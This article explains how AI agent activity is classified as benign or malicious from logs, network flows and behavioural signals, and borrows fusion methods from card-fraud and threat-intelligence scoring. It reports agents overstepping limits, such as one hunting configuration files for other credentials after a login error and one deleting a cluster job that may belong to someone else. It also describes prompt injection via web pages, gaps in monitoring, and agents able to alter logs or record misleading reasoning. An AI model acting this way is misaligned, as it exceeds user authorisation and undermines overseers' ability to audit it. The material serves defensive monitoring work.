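# Classifying AI agent activity as benign or malicious from combined logs, network traces and behavioural signals

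## What agents leave on record and how a classifier judges it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It plans a step, calls outside software to carry it out and uses the result to plan the next step, until the task is finished. Companies use agents to write code, search documents and sort security alerts, often with access to the same files, accounts and networks as their staff. An agent with that access can also copy confidential data to an outside address, break into another organisation's servers or delete a database that other people need. Classifying agent activity means deciding from the records it leaves whether it was benign or malicious.

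These records are called telemetry, which is data that computers collect automatically while a system runs. Security teams have sorted telemetry into benign and malicious for decades, mostly for payments, logins and network connections. Agent activity is harder to classify because a single task leaves traces with several organisations, and usually none of them holds the full set. A harmful agent also often uses the same tools and permissions as a helpful one, so its individual steps can look ordinary.

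### One small task and its traces

Suppose an employee tells an agent to read the file venue.txt, check online whether the venue is still open, and send the answer to a colleague, Dana. The operator (whoever runs the software around the model) passes the request to the model provider with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The provider can log the account that made the request, the model, the time, the amount of text and, depending on its retention rules, the text itself.

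The model replies with a tool call, a request to outside software with a name and arguments, here "read file" and "venue.txt". The operator's software reads the file. The tool log gains an entry, the operating system can record that a process opened a file, and the file's contents go to the provider in the next prompt. On the network, all of this looks like one more encrypted connection to the provider.

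When an agent searches the web, the tool log can hold the query and the results. The operator's network equipment can log a flow, which consists of two addresses, a time and a byte count. The website logs a visit. However, if the provider runs the search tool on its own servers, the visit comes from the provider's address and the operator's network shows no connection to the site.

Then the agent sends the message. The tool log can record the recipient and the wording, and the messaging service logs which account messaged Dana. Unless the agent has its own account, the service's entry may look the same as it would if the employee had typed the message.

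A run is everything from the request to the message (some papers call it a session, episode or trace). Each source of telemetry is a stream, and the table lists the five main streams.

| Stream | What it shows | What it misses | Who can collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model prompts and responses | Instructions, the material the agent read, the tools it asked for, any reasoning the model returns | Whether the action took place, and its effects on the machine | Model provider; operator |
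| Tool calls | Tool name, arguments, result, time | What a program does after the call has started it | Operator; provider, where calls and results pass through the model |
| Operating-system events | Processes started, files opened, connections made | The task, and who asked for it | Operator, on its own machines |
| Network flows | Addresses, times, volumes | Encrypted content; anything that stays on the machine | Operator; provider and visited site, each for its own connections |
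| Identity and account logs | Which account or key acted, when and from where | Whether a person or an agent was using the account, and why | Provider, operator and visited site, each for its own accounts |

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu, Yu and Quinn, 2025) describes a gap between tracing an agent application and monitoring its system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Application tracing records what the agent set out to do but misses system actions outside the application's own process. If an agent launches a script, the tool log holds the command but may hold nothing about what the script did next. System-call monitors cover files and connections thoroughly but lack the context to tell a benign task from a malicious one. AgentSight addresses this gap by placing probes outside the agent, at the points where its encrypted traffic and system calls pass, and matching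 the prompts with the system events.

Some gaps in the record remain however many probes an operator installs. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, point out that an attacker's agent on an outside machine leaves only its messages in the victim's logs; its prompts and reasoning stay with the attacker. An agent inside the system can also be compromised, and may then deliberately log misleading reasoning. Records can also lack basic details. The public benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used records browser clicks by element number, without the text of the button or link, so a rule applied to the record cannot identify what the agent clicked.

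### Logging schemes

Streams are easier to join when they use the same names and identifiers. OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines common formats for telemetry, has drafted such names for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with start and end times, a set of attributes and a link to the operation that caused it. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for recording an agent's invocation, including the agent's name and identifier, the conversation identifier, the model and the numbers of input and output tokens (word fragments). Several of these fields, including the conversation identifier, apply only when the software has the value readily available.

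The tool-call record matters most for classification, but by default it contains little detail. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* list eight attributes for it. They recommend recording the tool's name and, where available, a call identifier, but make the arguments and result opt-in and warn that both may contain sensitive information. The document also makes prompts and outputs opt-in, citing storage costs, regulation, and the need to keep user data under separate access controls. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, it suggests storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference in the span. With the default settings, an operator could see that the agent in the example called a messaging tool at 10:42, but not what it sent or to whom.

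These conventions may still change. *Moved*, a notice on OpenTelemetry's site, directs readers to a separate repository for the current text. According to a vendor's blog post, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the move took place in June 2026, and on 21 August the repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release.

AgentTrace, a Python package from Berkeley, collects more. AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, divide an agent's activity into three surfaces:

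- The operational surface covers the methods that the agent's code calls, with arguments, return values and durations. The package wraps each public method so that it emits one event at the start and another on completion or error.
- The cognitive surface covers prompts, completions and whatever reasoning, plans or reflections the package can extract from the model's output.
- The contextual surface covers exchanges with the outside: web requests, database queries, caches and file systems.

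Every event records a unique identifier, the surface, a timestamp and the identifiers of its trace and span, so an analyst can start from a database query and work back to the method call and the model output that preceded it. The package can record the cognitive surface only if the model exposes its reasoning in a form the package recognises. Contextual events go mainly to an OpenTelemetry backend, and copying them to local files is optional, so someone who receives only the files may have no record of the agent's dealings with the outside world. The paper reports no experiments, so its claim of low overhead rests on the design, and it does not test whether the records help to detect anything. Zhang and colleagues later used the schema for detection, and moved the logs to an isolated, append-only store that the agents could neither read nor alter. This is a sensible precaution, because an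 agent with broad access to a machine may be able to edit the log files on it.

AgentTrace can be compared with the logging schemes in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, where Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026 on how software records, structures and analyses agent activity. They found that schemes commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep reasoning or the permissions under which an agent acted. Most schemes record from inside the agent's own software, a smaller group observes from outside, at gateways or system interfaces, and only a few do both. Records often lack links between agents or between an agent and an outside service. Shared field names do not solve all of these problems, because two systems can use the same record type for different things.

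### Four things that "malicious" can mean

When an attacker directs the agent, the purpose is clearest in the prompts the attacker writes, although the attacker can disguise it by describing the job as a legitimate test or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. The attacker is often also the operator and controls the operator's logs, so only the model provider and the victims can supply independent evidence.

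An agent working for an honest user may also do harm because of prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material it reads. In the example, a web page about the venue might contain an instruction to forward venue.txt to a stranger. By default, OpenTelemetry does not record the search result, which is the link between the user's innocent request and the harmful outgoing message.

An agent sometimes exceeds its authority even when nobody has planted anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began to search environment variables and configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, since the agent was trying to help, and lists it separately from that of a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. The two could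 look the same in a log that records only actions.

The last meaning is carelessness. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it might have been someone else's. Anthropic blocks this kind of act, though few people would call it malicious.

Studies differ in which behaviour they try to detect. Anthropic tuned its classifier for overeager acts and honest mistakes, and its list of reasons for dangerous behaviour does not include a malicious user. The benchmark in Zhang and colleagues counts harm as unsafe whether it results from a malicious request or careless work. A detection rate from one of these settings is therefore weak evidence of the rate in the other.

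### Permission that no log holds

A port scan probes a machine to find out which services it offers. The scan is routine work if the machine's owner has hired someone to test it, but otherwise it may be the start of a break-in. The network traffic can be the same in both cases, and the contract authorising the test is stored elsewhere, for example in an email. None of the eight attributes that OpenTelemetry lists for a tool call records who authorised the call.

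Even when permission is on record, its scope may be unclear. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second language model decides whether risky actions may go ahead, instead of a human clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced in August 2026 that this is the standard setting on several paid plans. Anthropic had tested this classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what its employees wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through, or roughly nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger correctly but misjudged consent. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history.

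The 17% figure is rough because it comes from 52 cases at a single company. The cause of the misses seems more likely to apply elsewhere, because people give vague instructions in every setting. Anthropic reports that it tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's prompt, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

Delegation makes it even harder to tell what a user has authorised. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent's log shows the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally appear, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the work is delegated, while the original request is still visible.

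### Rules, profiles and trained classifiers

A signature rule describes known malicious activity and fires when records match it. It can cover one event, such as a command that uploads a password file, or a sequence, such as access to sensitive data followed by a transfer to an outside address. Rules take little computing power to run, and an analyst can see why one fired. However, attackers can evade them by disguising a command, and rules miss attacks their authors did not foresee.

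Anomaly detection learns a profile of normal behaviour from past activity and flags departures from it. Some of the systems in the survey by Wang and colleagues learn what is normal from earlier runs, using features such as timing, the order of actions and the movement of data. Others look for a fixed warning sign within the current run, such as an agent repeating the same calls without making progress. Anomaly detection can catch an attack that nobody has described before. It also flags unusual but benign work, so an agent that takes on a new kind of task every day triggers many false alarms.

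In supervised classification, people label past cases as benign or malicious, and an algorithm learns to tell them apart. The trained classifier usually gives each new case a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system raises an alarm. The classifier's accuracy depends on its labels, so the problem of permission arises here too. If the labellers could not know whether someone had approved an action, the classifier is trained on their guesses.

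Anthropic's classifier is a general language model with a written policy in its prompt, which it applies to each case much as a human reviewer would. It does not neatly fit any of the descriptions above.

A detector can judge a single action, a whole run, an agent over many runs, or an account that may control many agents. Judging single actions allows the system to block one before it happens. Judging larger units can reveal a plan spread over many innocent-looking steps, if the logs carry the identifiers needed to group those steps. The detector also needs a rule for combining verdicts on small units into a verdict on a larger one. Zhang and colleagues judge actions and flag a run after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones.

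Results for different units are not comparable. On 10,000 real tool calls from its employees, Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of benign actions. If errors struck independently at that rate, a benign run with 100 such actions would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful block. (Real errors probably cluster, so the true chance may well be lower.)

### Combining the evidence

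Fusion means combining several streams, or the outputs of several detectors, into one judgement. It can happen at three levels.

The analyst can combine the streams at the feature level, merging them before any detector runs. One row of data might list a run's number of tool calls, the bytes it sent out and the new addresses it contacted, and a single classifier learns from all of them together. The classifier can then pick up combinations that may be abnormal even when each part is normal, such as reading a customer file and making a large upload within one minute. The records have to line up for this to work, so the streams need shared identifiers and clocks.

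Each stream can have its own detector, with a formula that combines the detectors' scores. Payment-fraud systems have worked versions of such formulas. Alternatively, each detector can give only a yes or a no, and a rule such as majority vote or required agreement decides the outcome.

Anthropic's classifier blocked an action only if two stages both flagged it, which reduced wrongful blocks but let more overeager actions through. The first stage was fast and was instructed to err towards blocking. On its own, it flagged 8.5% of benign actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower second stage re-examined the actions the first had flagged. With both stages, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

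More evidence does not always help a classifier. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's prose and the tool results. When the company added the withheld material, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's account of its own behaviour influenced the verdict. With tool calls alone, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages were worth including because they contain whatever evidence of permission exists.

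### The measures

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 runs, of which 20 are malicious. The counts here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 cases, 20 of them malicious, and flags 16 of the malicious cases and 49 of the 980 benign ones. Its recall, the share of malicious cases it flags, is 80%. Papers also call this the true-positive rate or the detection rate. Its false-negative rate, the share of malicious cases it misses, is 20%. Its false-positive rate, the share of benign cases it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are malicious, is 16 of 65, or about 25%. The base rate, the share of all cases that are malicious, is 2%.

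Recall uses only the malicious runs and the false-positive rate uses only the benign ones, so neither changes merely because malicious runs become rarer. Precision depends on both kinds of run and falls as the share of malicious runs falls, so a detector with good test results can still produce mostly false alarms.

All the figures except the base rate also depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice of threshold by measuring how well the detector ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two malicious cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign cases score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the malicious case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC averages over every possible threshold,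 including many that no operator would use because they raise too many alarms. A detector with a high AUROC may therefore still catch few malicious cases at a threshold its operator could use.

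## Payment fraud: combining rules, spending history and past cases

When someone pays by card, the bank that issued the card has moments to decide whether the buyer is the cardholder or a thief. Most of its evidence is weak. A purchase may be unusually large or going to a new address, but cardholders also make large purchases and send presents. Fraud researchers have developed several ways to combine weak signals into one score, and the same formulas can combine signals from an AI agent's logs, network traces and behaviour.

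### Adding up the evidence

The simplest method uses odds. Odds of 1 to 1,000 mean one fraudulent purchase for every 1,000 genuine ones. For each signal, the bank calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the share of frauds that show the signal divided by the share of genuine purchases that show it. If 30% of frauds and 3% of genuine purchases go to a new address, the ratio is 10.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. For two signals, A and B, it gives:

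odds after A and B = prior odds × [P(A | fraud) / P(A | genuine)] × [P(B | A, fraud) / P(B | A, genuine)]

The last fraction compares how common B is among frauds and among genuine purchases that already show A. If A and B are independent within each group, A makes no difference to this comparison, and the fraction is simply B's own likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms then turns the multiplication into a sum:

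log odds after A and B = log prior odds + log ratio of A + log ratio of B

Each detector can therefore add a number to a running total, positive if its signal is more common in frauds and negative if it is more common in genuine purchases.

Adding the logarithms of the signals' likelihood ratios gives the wrong odds if the signals overlap. Suppose the prior odds of fraud are 1 to 1,000 and signals A and B each have a ratio of 10. If they are independent, the odds rise to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. But suppose the bank buys the two scores from companies that look up the address in the same list. B appears whenever A does, so it adds no evidence once A is known, and the correct odds are 1 to 100, or about 1%. A bank that adds both logarithms overstates the odds tenfold.

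Agent telemetry contains many such repeats, because a single file read can leave traces in three streams. If three detectors each react to that file read, their alerts still reflect only one event.

### Leaving room for "undecided"

Likelihood ratios require counts from past cases, which a bank may not have for a new rule. With Dempster–Shafer theory, the bank can divide a total mass of 1 for each source of evidence between "malicious", "benign" and "undecided". Undecided mass is compatible with both malicious and benign activity but supports neither.

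Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other. The rule assigns each product to what the two verdicts have in common, so "malicious" and "undecided" together count as "malicious". The products of contradictory verdicts add up to the conflict, K. The rule discards these and divides the remaining products by 1 − K so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the first source assigns 0.6 to malicious and leaves 0.4 undecided, while the second assigns 0.5 to malicious and 0.2 to benign, and leaves 0.3 undecided.

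| | Source two: malicious (0.5) | Source two: benign (0.2) | Source two: undecided (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source one: malicious (0.6) | 0.30 malicious | 0.12 conflict | 0.18 malicious |
| Source one: undecided (0.4) | 0.20 malicious | 0.08 benign | 0.12 undecided |

The products come to 0.68 for malicious, 0.08 for benign and 0.12 for undecided, with a conflict of 0.12. Dividing the first three by their sum, 0.88, gives about 0.77, 0.09 and 0.14. The belief that the case is malicious is therefore 0.77, and the plausibility, which adds the undecided mass, is 0.91.

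*Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer models for combining multiple sources of evidence* (2021), a study of a payment-fraud system, lists two advantages over a purely Bayesian method. The system gives this interval, and it doesn't need an estimate of the prior probability. The missing prior is also a weakness, because the 0.77 doesn't account for how rare malicious cases are, so an operator should not read it as a 77% chance.

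### The 2009 card-fraud system

*Credit card fraud detection* (Panigrahi, Kundu and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that starts with two rules, then uses Dempster's rule for the current purchase and Bayes' rule for the card's history.

- The address rule fires when the billing and delivery addresses differ. It puts 0.6 on fraud and leaves 0.4 undecided. The researchers chose these values by hand, as a compromise between false alarms and missed frauds.
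- The amount rule compares the purchase with clusters of the cardholder's past amounts. A purchase fits the pattern if at least nine recorded purchases lie within 2% of the credit limit from it. Otherwise the rule puts 1 − ε/v on fraud, where ε is that 2% margin and v is the purchase's average distance from the clusters. If v is 8% of the credit limit, the mass on fraud is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

Neither rule assigns mass to "genuine", so the two cannot conflict. Dempster's rule therefore combines masses a and b on fraud into 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). If a purchase triggers both rules, with masses of 0.6 and 0.75, the combined belief in fraud is 0.90.

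The system approves a purchase if its belief that the purchase is fraudulent is below 0.3. Above 0.7, it declares fraud, and staff check with the cardholder. Between these thresholds, the purchase goes through, but the system adds the card number to a table of suspects and waits for the next purchase. An address mismatch alone scores 0.6, so sending a present to another address is not enough to prompt a call from the bank.

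The system uses the card's history when the next purchase also falls in the middle range. It keeps a file of genuine purchases for each cardholder and a shared file of past frauds. It sorts the time since the previous purchase into one of four bands: up to 8 hours, 8 to 16, 16 to 24, or more than 24. It then compares how common that band is in each file, which amounts to a likelihood ratio, and uses Bayes' rule to update the earlier belief. Finally, it uses Dempster's rule to combine the updated belief with the new purchase's score.

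In the paper's worked example, a card first scores 0.55. The next purchase comes 8 to 16 hours later and scores 0.62. Gaps of that length precede 24.5% of past frauds and 28.9% of the cardholder's genuine purchases, so the earlier belief in fraud drops slightly, from 0.55 to 0.51. Combining 0.51 with 0.62 gives 1 − 0.49 × 0.38, or 0.81, and the system declares fraud.

This alarm came from combining two middling scores. Panigrahi and colleagues credit Bayesian learning with the detection, but the Bayesian step lowered the suspicion score, which would have been 0.83 without it.

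This carries the same risk of double counting as before. Suppose a cardholder sends two ordinarily priced presents to her sister, and each purchase scores 0.6 because of the address mismatch. If the time gap is evidence neither for nor against fraud, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and the bank calls her about fraud, although both scores have the same innocent cause. The published procedure includes a step that clears a card once its combined score falls below 0.3, but this step never takes effect. It runs only when the current purchase scores at least 0.3, and the combined score can't be lower than that purchase's score.

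The Bayesian step also discards the distinction between "genuine" and "undecided" that made Dempster–Shafer theory attractive. To apply Bayes' rule to a 0.55 belief in fraud, the system treats the remaining 0.45 as the probability that the purchase is genuine, even though that mass originally meant "undecided".

Dempster's rule assumes that sources are distinct, so it double-counts evidence when they overlap. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) introduced a "cautious rule" for sources that may overlap. Combining a belief with an identical copy of itself under this rule leaves it unchanged, so the two presents would stay at 0.6. The drawback is that two independent sources with identical beliefs would not reinforce each other either.

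### The simulated test

Panigrahi and colleagues had no real card data, so they wrote a simulator. It switches at random between a genuine and a fraudulent state, each with its own purchase rate and its own bell curve of amounts. They tested nine settings. In the first, the genuine cardholder buys twice in 72 hours and spends 10% of the credit limit on average, while the thief buys eight times and spends 50%. In the last, both buy four times and spend 20%. For each setting, they averaged the results of 50 runs of 100 transactions, with 1,000 genuine and 400 fraudulent purchases in the history files.

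With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7, average recall was 81% and the false-positive rate was 4%. Reducing the lower threshold to 0.2 raised recall to 83% and the false-positive rate to 8%. The strictest pair, 0.35 and 0.85, gave 71% recall and a 2% false-positive rate. The paper's conclusion reports the best case, recall of "up to" 98% with false positives below 10%, not the average.

The researchers also compared their system with CARDWATCH, an earlier neural network that learned each customer's spending. Dempster's rule on its own improved recall by about 15 to 20 percentage points but produced more false alarms. Adding the Bayesian step improved recall further and cut the false-positive rate to around 5%. A longer history of genuine transactions reduced false alarms, and a longer history of fraud improved recall. This suggests the purchase history was useful on average, even though it did not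 cause the alarm in the worked example.

These results are weak evidence about real fraud. The same team designed the simulated thief and the detector, and in most settings the thief's transactions differed from the cardholder's in amount or timing, both of which the detector measures. The simulator's description covers times and amounts but not delivery addresses, so it is unclear how the address rule contributed.

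Fraud was also far too common in the simulation, where the chance of switching from the genuine to the fraudulent state ranged from 20% to 80%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives a fraud rate of 0.173% for a widely used set of real card transactions. At that rate, a detector with 81% recall and 4% false positives would raise about 28 false alarms for every fraud it caught.

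### When the sources contradict each other

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. Dezert, Tchamova and Han give this version of his example in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*. One doctor assigns 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a brain tumour, while another assigns 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, with a product of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the remaining 0.99 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides 0.01 by 0.01, so the tumour becomes certain even though both doctors thought it unlikely.

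The same could happen to an operator who monitors agents. A network detector might assign most of its mass to data theft, while a tool-log detector assigns most of its mass to an authorised backup. If both assign a little mass to a software fault, the rule would return a fault with certainty.

Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. The first doctor puts no mass on concussion, which means it is impossible, and few doctors would mean that. R Project's *Zadeh Example* credits this argument to Rolf Haenni and then models the case differently, so that the patient has whatever one doctor or the other diagnosed. If each doctor is 99% sure of the favoured diagnosis, the odds are about 50 to 1 against the tumour. *DSmT*, which proposes rival rules, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original problem open. This objection is correct, but the defence is still useful in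 practice because a bank or operator can choose its own inputs.

A common precaution is discounting, which moves part of each source's mass to "undecided" in case the source is unreliable. Discounting each of Zadeh's doctors by 10% is enough to remove the absurd result. Dempster's rule then puts about 0.41 on meningitis, 0.41 on concussion, 0.13 on the tumour and 0.05 on undecided.

Other rules keep the conflict instead of discarding it. According to *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, one alternative leaves 0.99 undecided in Zadeh's example, and another puts 0.81 on "meningitis or concussion". A largely undecided result may be more useful to a monitoring team than a confident one, because the team can see that the sources disagree and that a person should review the case.

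Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the dispute with an electrical circuit in which the currents through three lamps represented the three diagnoses. When they joined the two doctors' circuits, the lamps' shares of the current were about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and they concluded that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. The combined values came from circuit-simulation software. More importantly, the currents add by design, so averaging is the expected result, and the experiment provides little evidence about how to weigh conflicting testimony.

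### Learning the combination from past cases

A bank with enough labelled cases can train a model to combine the signals. In stacking, the bank trains several detectors on some of its past transactions and runs them on others they have not seen. It then trains another model, the combiner, to predict fraud from the detectors' scores on those unseen transactions. If the bank used scores from the training transactions instead, a detector that had memorised them would appear perfectly accurate, and the combiner would give its scores too much weight.

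Stacking can also correct for overlap between detectors. If the combiner is a weighted sum of the detectors' scores, it can give two near-identical detectors about half the weight each, whereas a simple sum of log likelihood ratios would count both in full. Panigrahi and colleagues describe a 1997 system by Stolfo and colleagues that used stacking to combine four kinds of classifier. They also note that such systems let banks share what they have learned about fraud by exchanging trained classifiers.

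Boosted trees learn directly from the features of each transaction by building a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They can detect risky combinations, such as a large purchase for a new address an hour after a password change, without anyone writing a rule.

Graph features add evidence from outside the transaction. The bank links cards, devices, addresses and merchants that appear together, then gives the boosted trees numbers such as how many cards a device has used this week or how many links separate it from a known fraud. For AI agents, an analyst could link accounts that share a payment method or an access key. The bank must calculate the features using only what it knew at the time of each transaction. Otherwise, frauds discovered later leak into the features and the detector looks better in testing than it will in use.

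### What an alarm is worth

To turn scores into decisions, Panigrahi and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximised recall minus the false-positive rate (81% minus 4%). This gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of the false-positive rate, regardless of how much a fraud or a phone call costs and how rare fraud is.

With a cost-based threshold, the bank checks a purchase when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs the bank $5 and always prevents the loss if the purchase is fraudulent. With a fraud probability p and a possible loss L, the expected saving is p × L, so the check is worthwhile when p is greater than 5/L. For a $500 purchase the threshold is 1%, and for a $20 purchase it is 25%. If staff can make only 100 checks a day, they should check the 100 purchases with the largest expected savings. A fuller calculation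 would add the cost of annoying an honest customer.

This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in 100 purchases with a score of 1% is fraudulent. The 2009 system's scores can't be read as fraud rates, because they start from masses that the researchers chose by hand. *Reducing Fraud Detection Costs in Credit Card Transactions* combines classification and clustering algorithms through probabilistic and Dempster–Shafer fusion. It uses two months of Brazilian bank data from 2004 and evaluates the algorithms with a cost function instead of accuracy alone.

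The loss caused by an AI agent is often harder to estimate than the loss from a fraudulent purchase, which has a price. The damage from a deleted database, for example, depends on what it held and whether anyone kept a copy.

### Late and missing labels

Learned detectors depend on labels, which banks get slowly. Investigators can check only a small share of transactions, mostly those the system has already flagged. For the rest, the bank waits to see whether the cardholder complains. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their statements, so some frauds are recorded as genuine purchases.

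The bank therefore has a few recent labels for suspicious cases and many older labels for everything else. If it pools them, the old cases outweigh the new ones, and the detector learns about new types of fraud slowly. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* describes a learning strategy, proposed by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, that uses both investigators' feedback and delayed labels. The system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) trains one classifier on the delayed labels and another on the feedback, and a weight between 0 and 1 sets how much each contributes to the final score.

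That arrangement helps with the delay, but the feedback is still selective. If the current detector never flags a certain kind of fraud, investigators never look at it, and the feedback classifier gets no examples of it. Active learning partly addresses this by having the system choose some cases for investigation because their labels would be informative. Each of these checks takes time that an investigator could have spent on a more suspicious purchase.

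Delayed labels are especially harmful when fraud comes in bursts. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* describes card data in which 37.5% of consecutive frauds fell within 60 seconds of each other. A burst can be over before anyone has labelled its first transaction. A random split can also spoil a test by putting part of a burst in the training data and the rest in the test data. A fairer test keeps the transactions in order and trains only on labels that had already arrived.

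Organisations that run AI agents face the same delays, and their users usually receive nothing like a card statement to prompt them to check what the agents did in their name.

### When the shopper is an AI agent

The 2009 system assumes that a person is doing the shopping. Many websites make the same assumption and look for bots by checking for unusually fast clicks or traffic from data centres. An AI agent that shops for an honest user may compare 50 shops in a minute and buy at four in the morning. A thief's software may do the same while it tests stolen card numbers. These signals used to separate people from bots, and most bots at a checkout were unwelcome. As more customers use agents, the signals appear in more genuine purchases, so their likelihood ratios fall.

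Visa lists bot detectors that "can mistakenly block legitimate agentic transactions" among the difficulties for merchants, but gives no error rate. It also reports that AI-driven traffic to US retail sites grew by more than 4,700% in a year, a figure that ETCentric's *Visa Intros Agentic Shopping Protocol as AI Shopping Surges* traces to Adobe. Without a starting level, the figure does not show what share of this traffic is now AI-driven. Visa's *From bot to buyer* reports that transactions initiated by malicious bots rose 25% over six months, and 40% in the United States. Visa has an interest in these numbers because it promotes a scheme to address these problems.

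That scheme is the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa developed with the internet company Cloudflare and launched in October 2025 with support from Microsoft, Shopify and Adyen, according to Axios' *Visa preps for AI holiday shoppers, agentic commerce* (2025). Following Visa's technical rules, an approved agent's software uses a private key to add a cryptographic signature to its messages, and the merchant checks the signature with the matching public key. A bot without the private key can claim to be an approved agent but cannot produce a valid signature. Digital Transactions reports that agents can also send merchants other information through the protocol, and mentions a similar effort by PayPal and Google.

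Mastercard has its own scheme, Agent Pay. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, that both card networks rely on the same authentication layer, Web Bot Auth, which lets companies such as Cloudflare verify an agent's traffic. A merchant could therefore use much of the same infrastructure for either network.

A valid signature is a useful new signal for a fraud detector because it lets the bank or merchant build a separate profile for each agent service, instead of judging software against a human's habits. A missing signature is weaker evidence, because an honest user's agent may not have joined a signing scheme.

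A signature also cannot show that the user wanted the purchase. If a prompt injection on a web page causes an approved agent to buy gift cards for a stranger, the agent signs the order with the same valid key. To detect this, the detector needs evidence of what the user asked for, or at least a spending history in which the gift cards look unusual.

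## Threat detection: shared indicators, accumulated alerts and votes among detectors

Security teams rely on other organisations' records as well as their own, because attackers often reuse the same servers and files against several victims. If one company finds the server that collected its stolen data, other companies can search their network logs for that server's address.

### Shared indicators

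The server's address is an indicator, a shareable trace of a known attack. Other common indicators are domains and file hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. Checking logs against a list of indicators takes little computing power, and a match is often strong evidence, but it is harder to know which indicators to trust and for how long.

MISP is an open-source platform on which organisations exchange indicators. Each organisation can run its own copy, and the copies pass records to one another, so an indicator may go through several organisations before it reaches someone who uses it. Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, report that one private-sector community had 1,531 users from 761 organisations by December 2017 and had shared about a million records. CIRCL, the Luxembourg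 incident-response centre that helps develop MISP, puts the total at more than 7.3 million in its slides *MISP and Decaying of Indicators* (2024). With so many records, users cannot ask each contributor how sure they were of an indicator.

MISP can therefore give each indicator a score from 0 to 100, which starts at a "base score" and falls as the indicator ages. Mokaddem and colleagues define the base score as:

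base score = tag weight × tag score + source weight × source confidence

The tag score and the source confidence each range from 0 to 1, and their two weights add up to 100. Tags are labels, such as "completely reliable", that contributors attach to an indicator. Source confidence is how much the receiving organisation trusts the contributor.

In an example from MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019), an indicator has two tags. One rates its source as completely reliable, worth 100, and the other rates how readily a victim would accept the phishing message, worth 75. With equal weights, the base score is 87.5. This score is useful for deciding which indicators to load first, but it isn't the probability that an indicator is correct, because it combines trust in the source with how convincing the message is.

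According to CIRCL, the version of the formula that MISP's developers released uses only the tags and leaves out source confidence. A contributor who overstates the reliability of a report can therefore raise its score. Mokaddem and colleagues also warn that an adversary could share false indicators to harm organisations or disrupt a sharing community, but leave that problem for later research.

The score then falls with time:

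score = base score × [1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ)]

Here t is the time since anyone last reported seeing the indicator, τ is its lifetime and δ is the decay speed. With δ below 1, the score falls slowly at first and quickly near the end. With δ above 1, most of the fall comes early.

Mokaddem and colleagues give a malware file's hash a base score of 80, a lifetime of 60 days and a δ of 0.3. After 30 days, t/τ is 0.5, and 0.5 to the power of 1/0.3 is about 0.10, so the score is 80 × (1 − 0.10), or about 72. The score falls to about 24 after 54 days and to zero after 60. An organisation can set a threshold, such as 30, below which the indicator no longer triggers alerts. If someone reports a new sighting, the score returns to 80 and the decay starts again.

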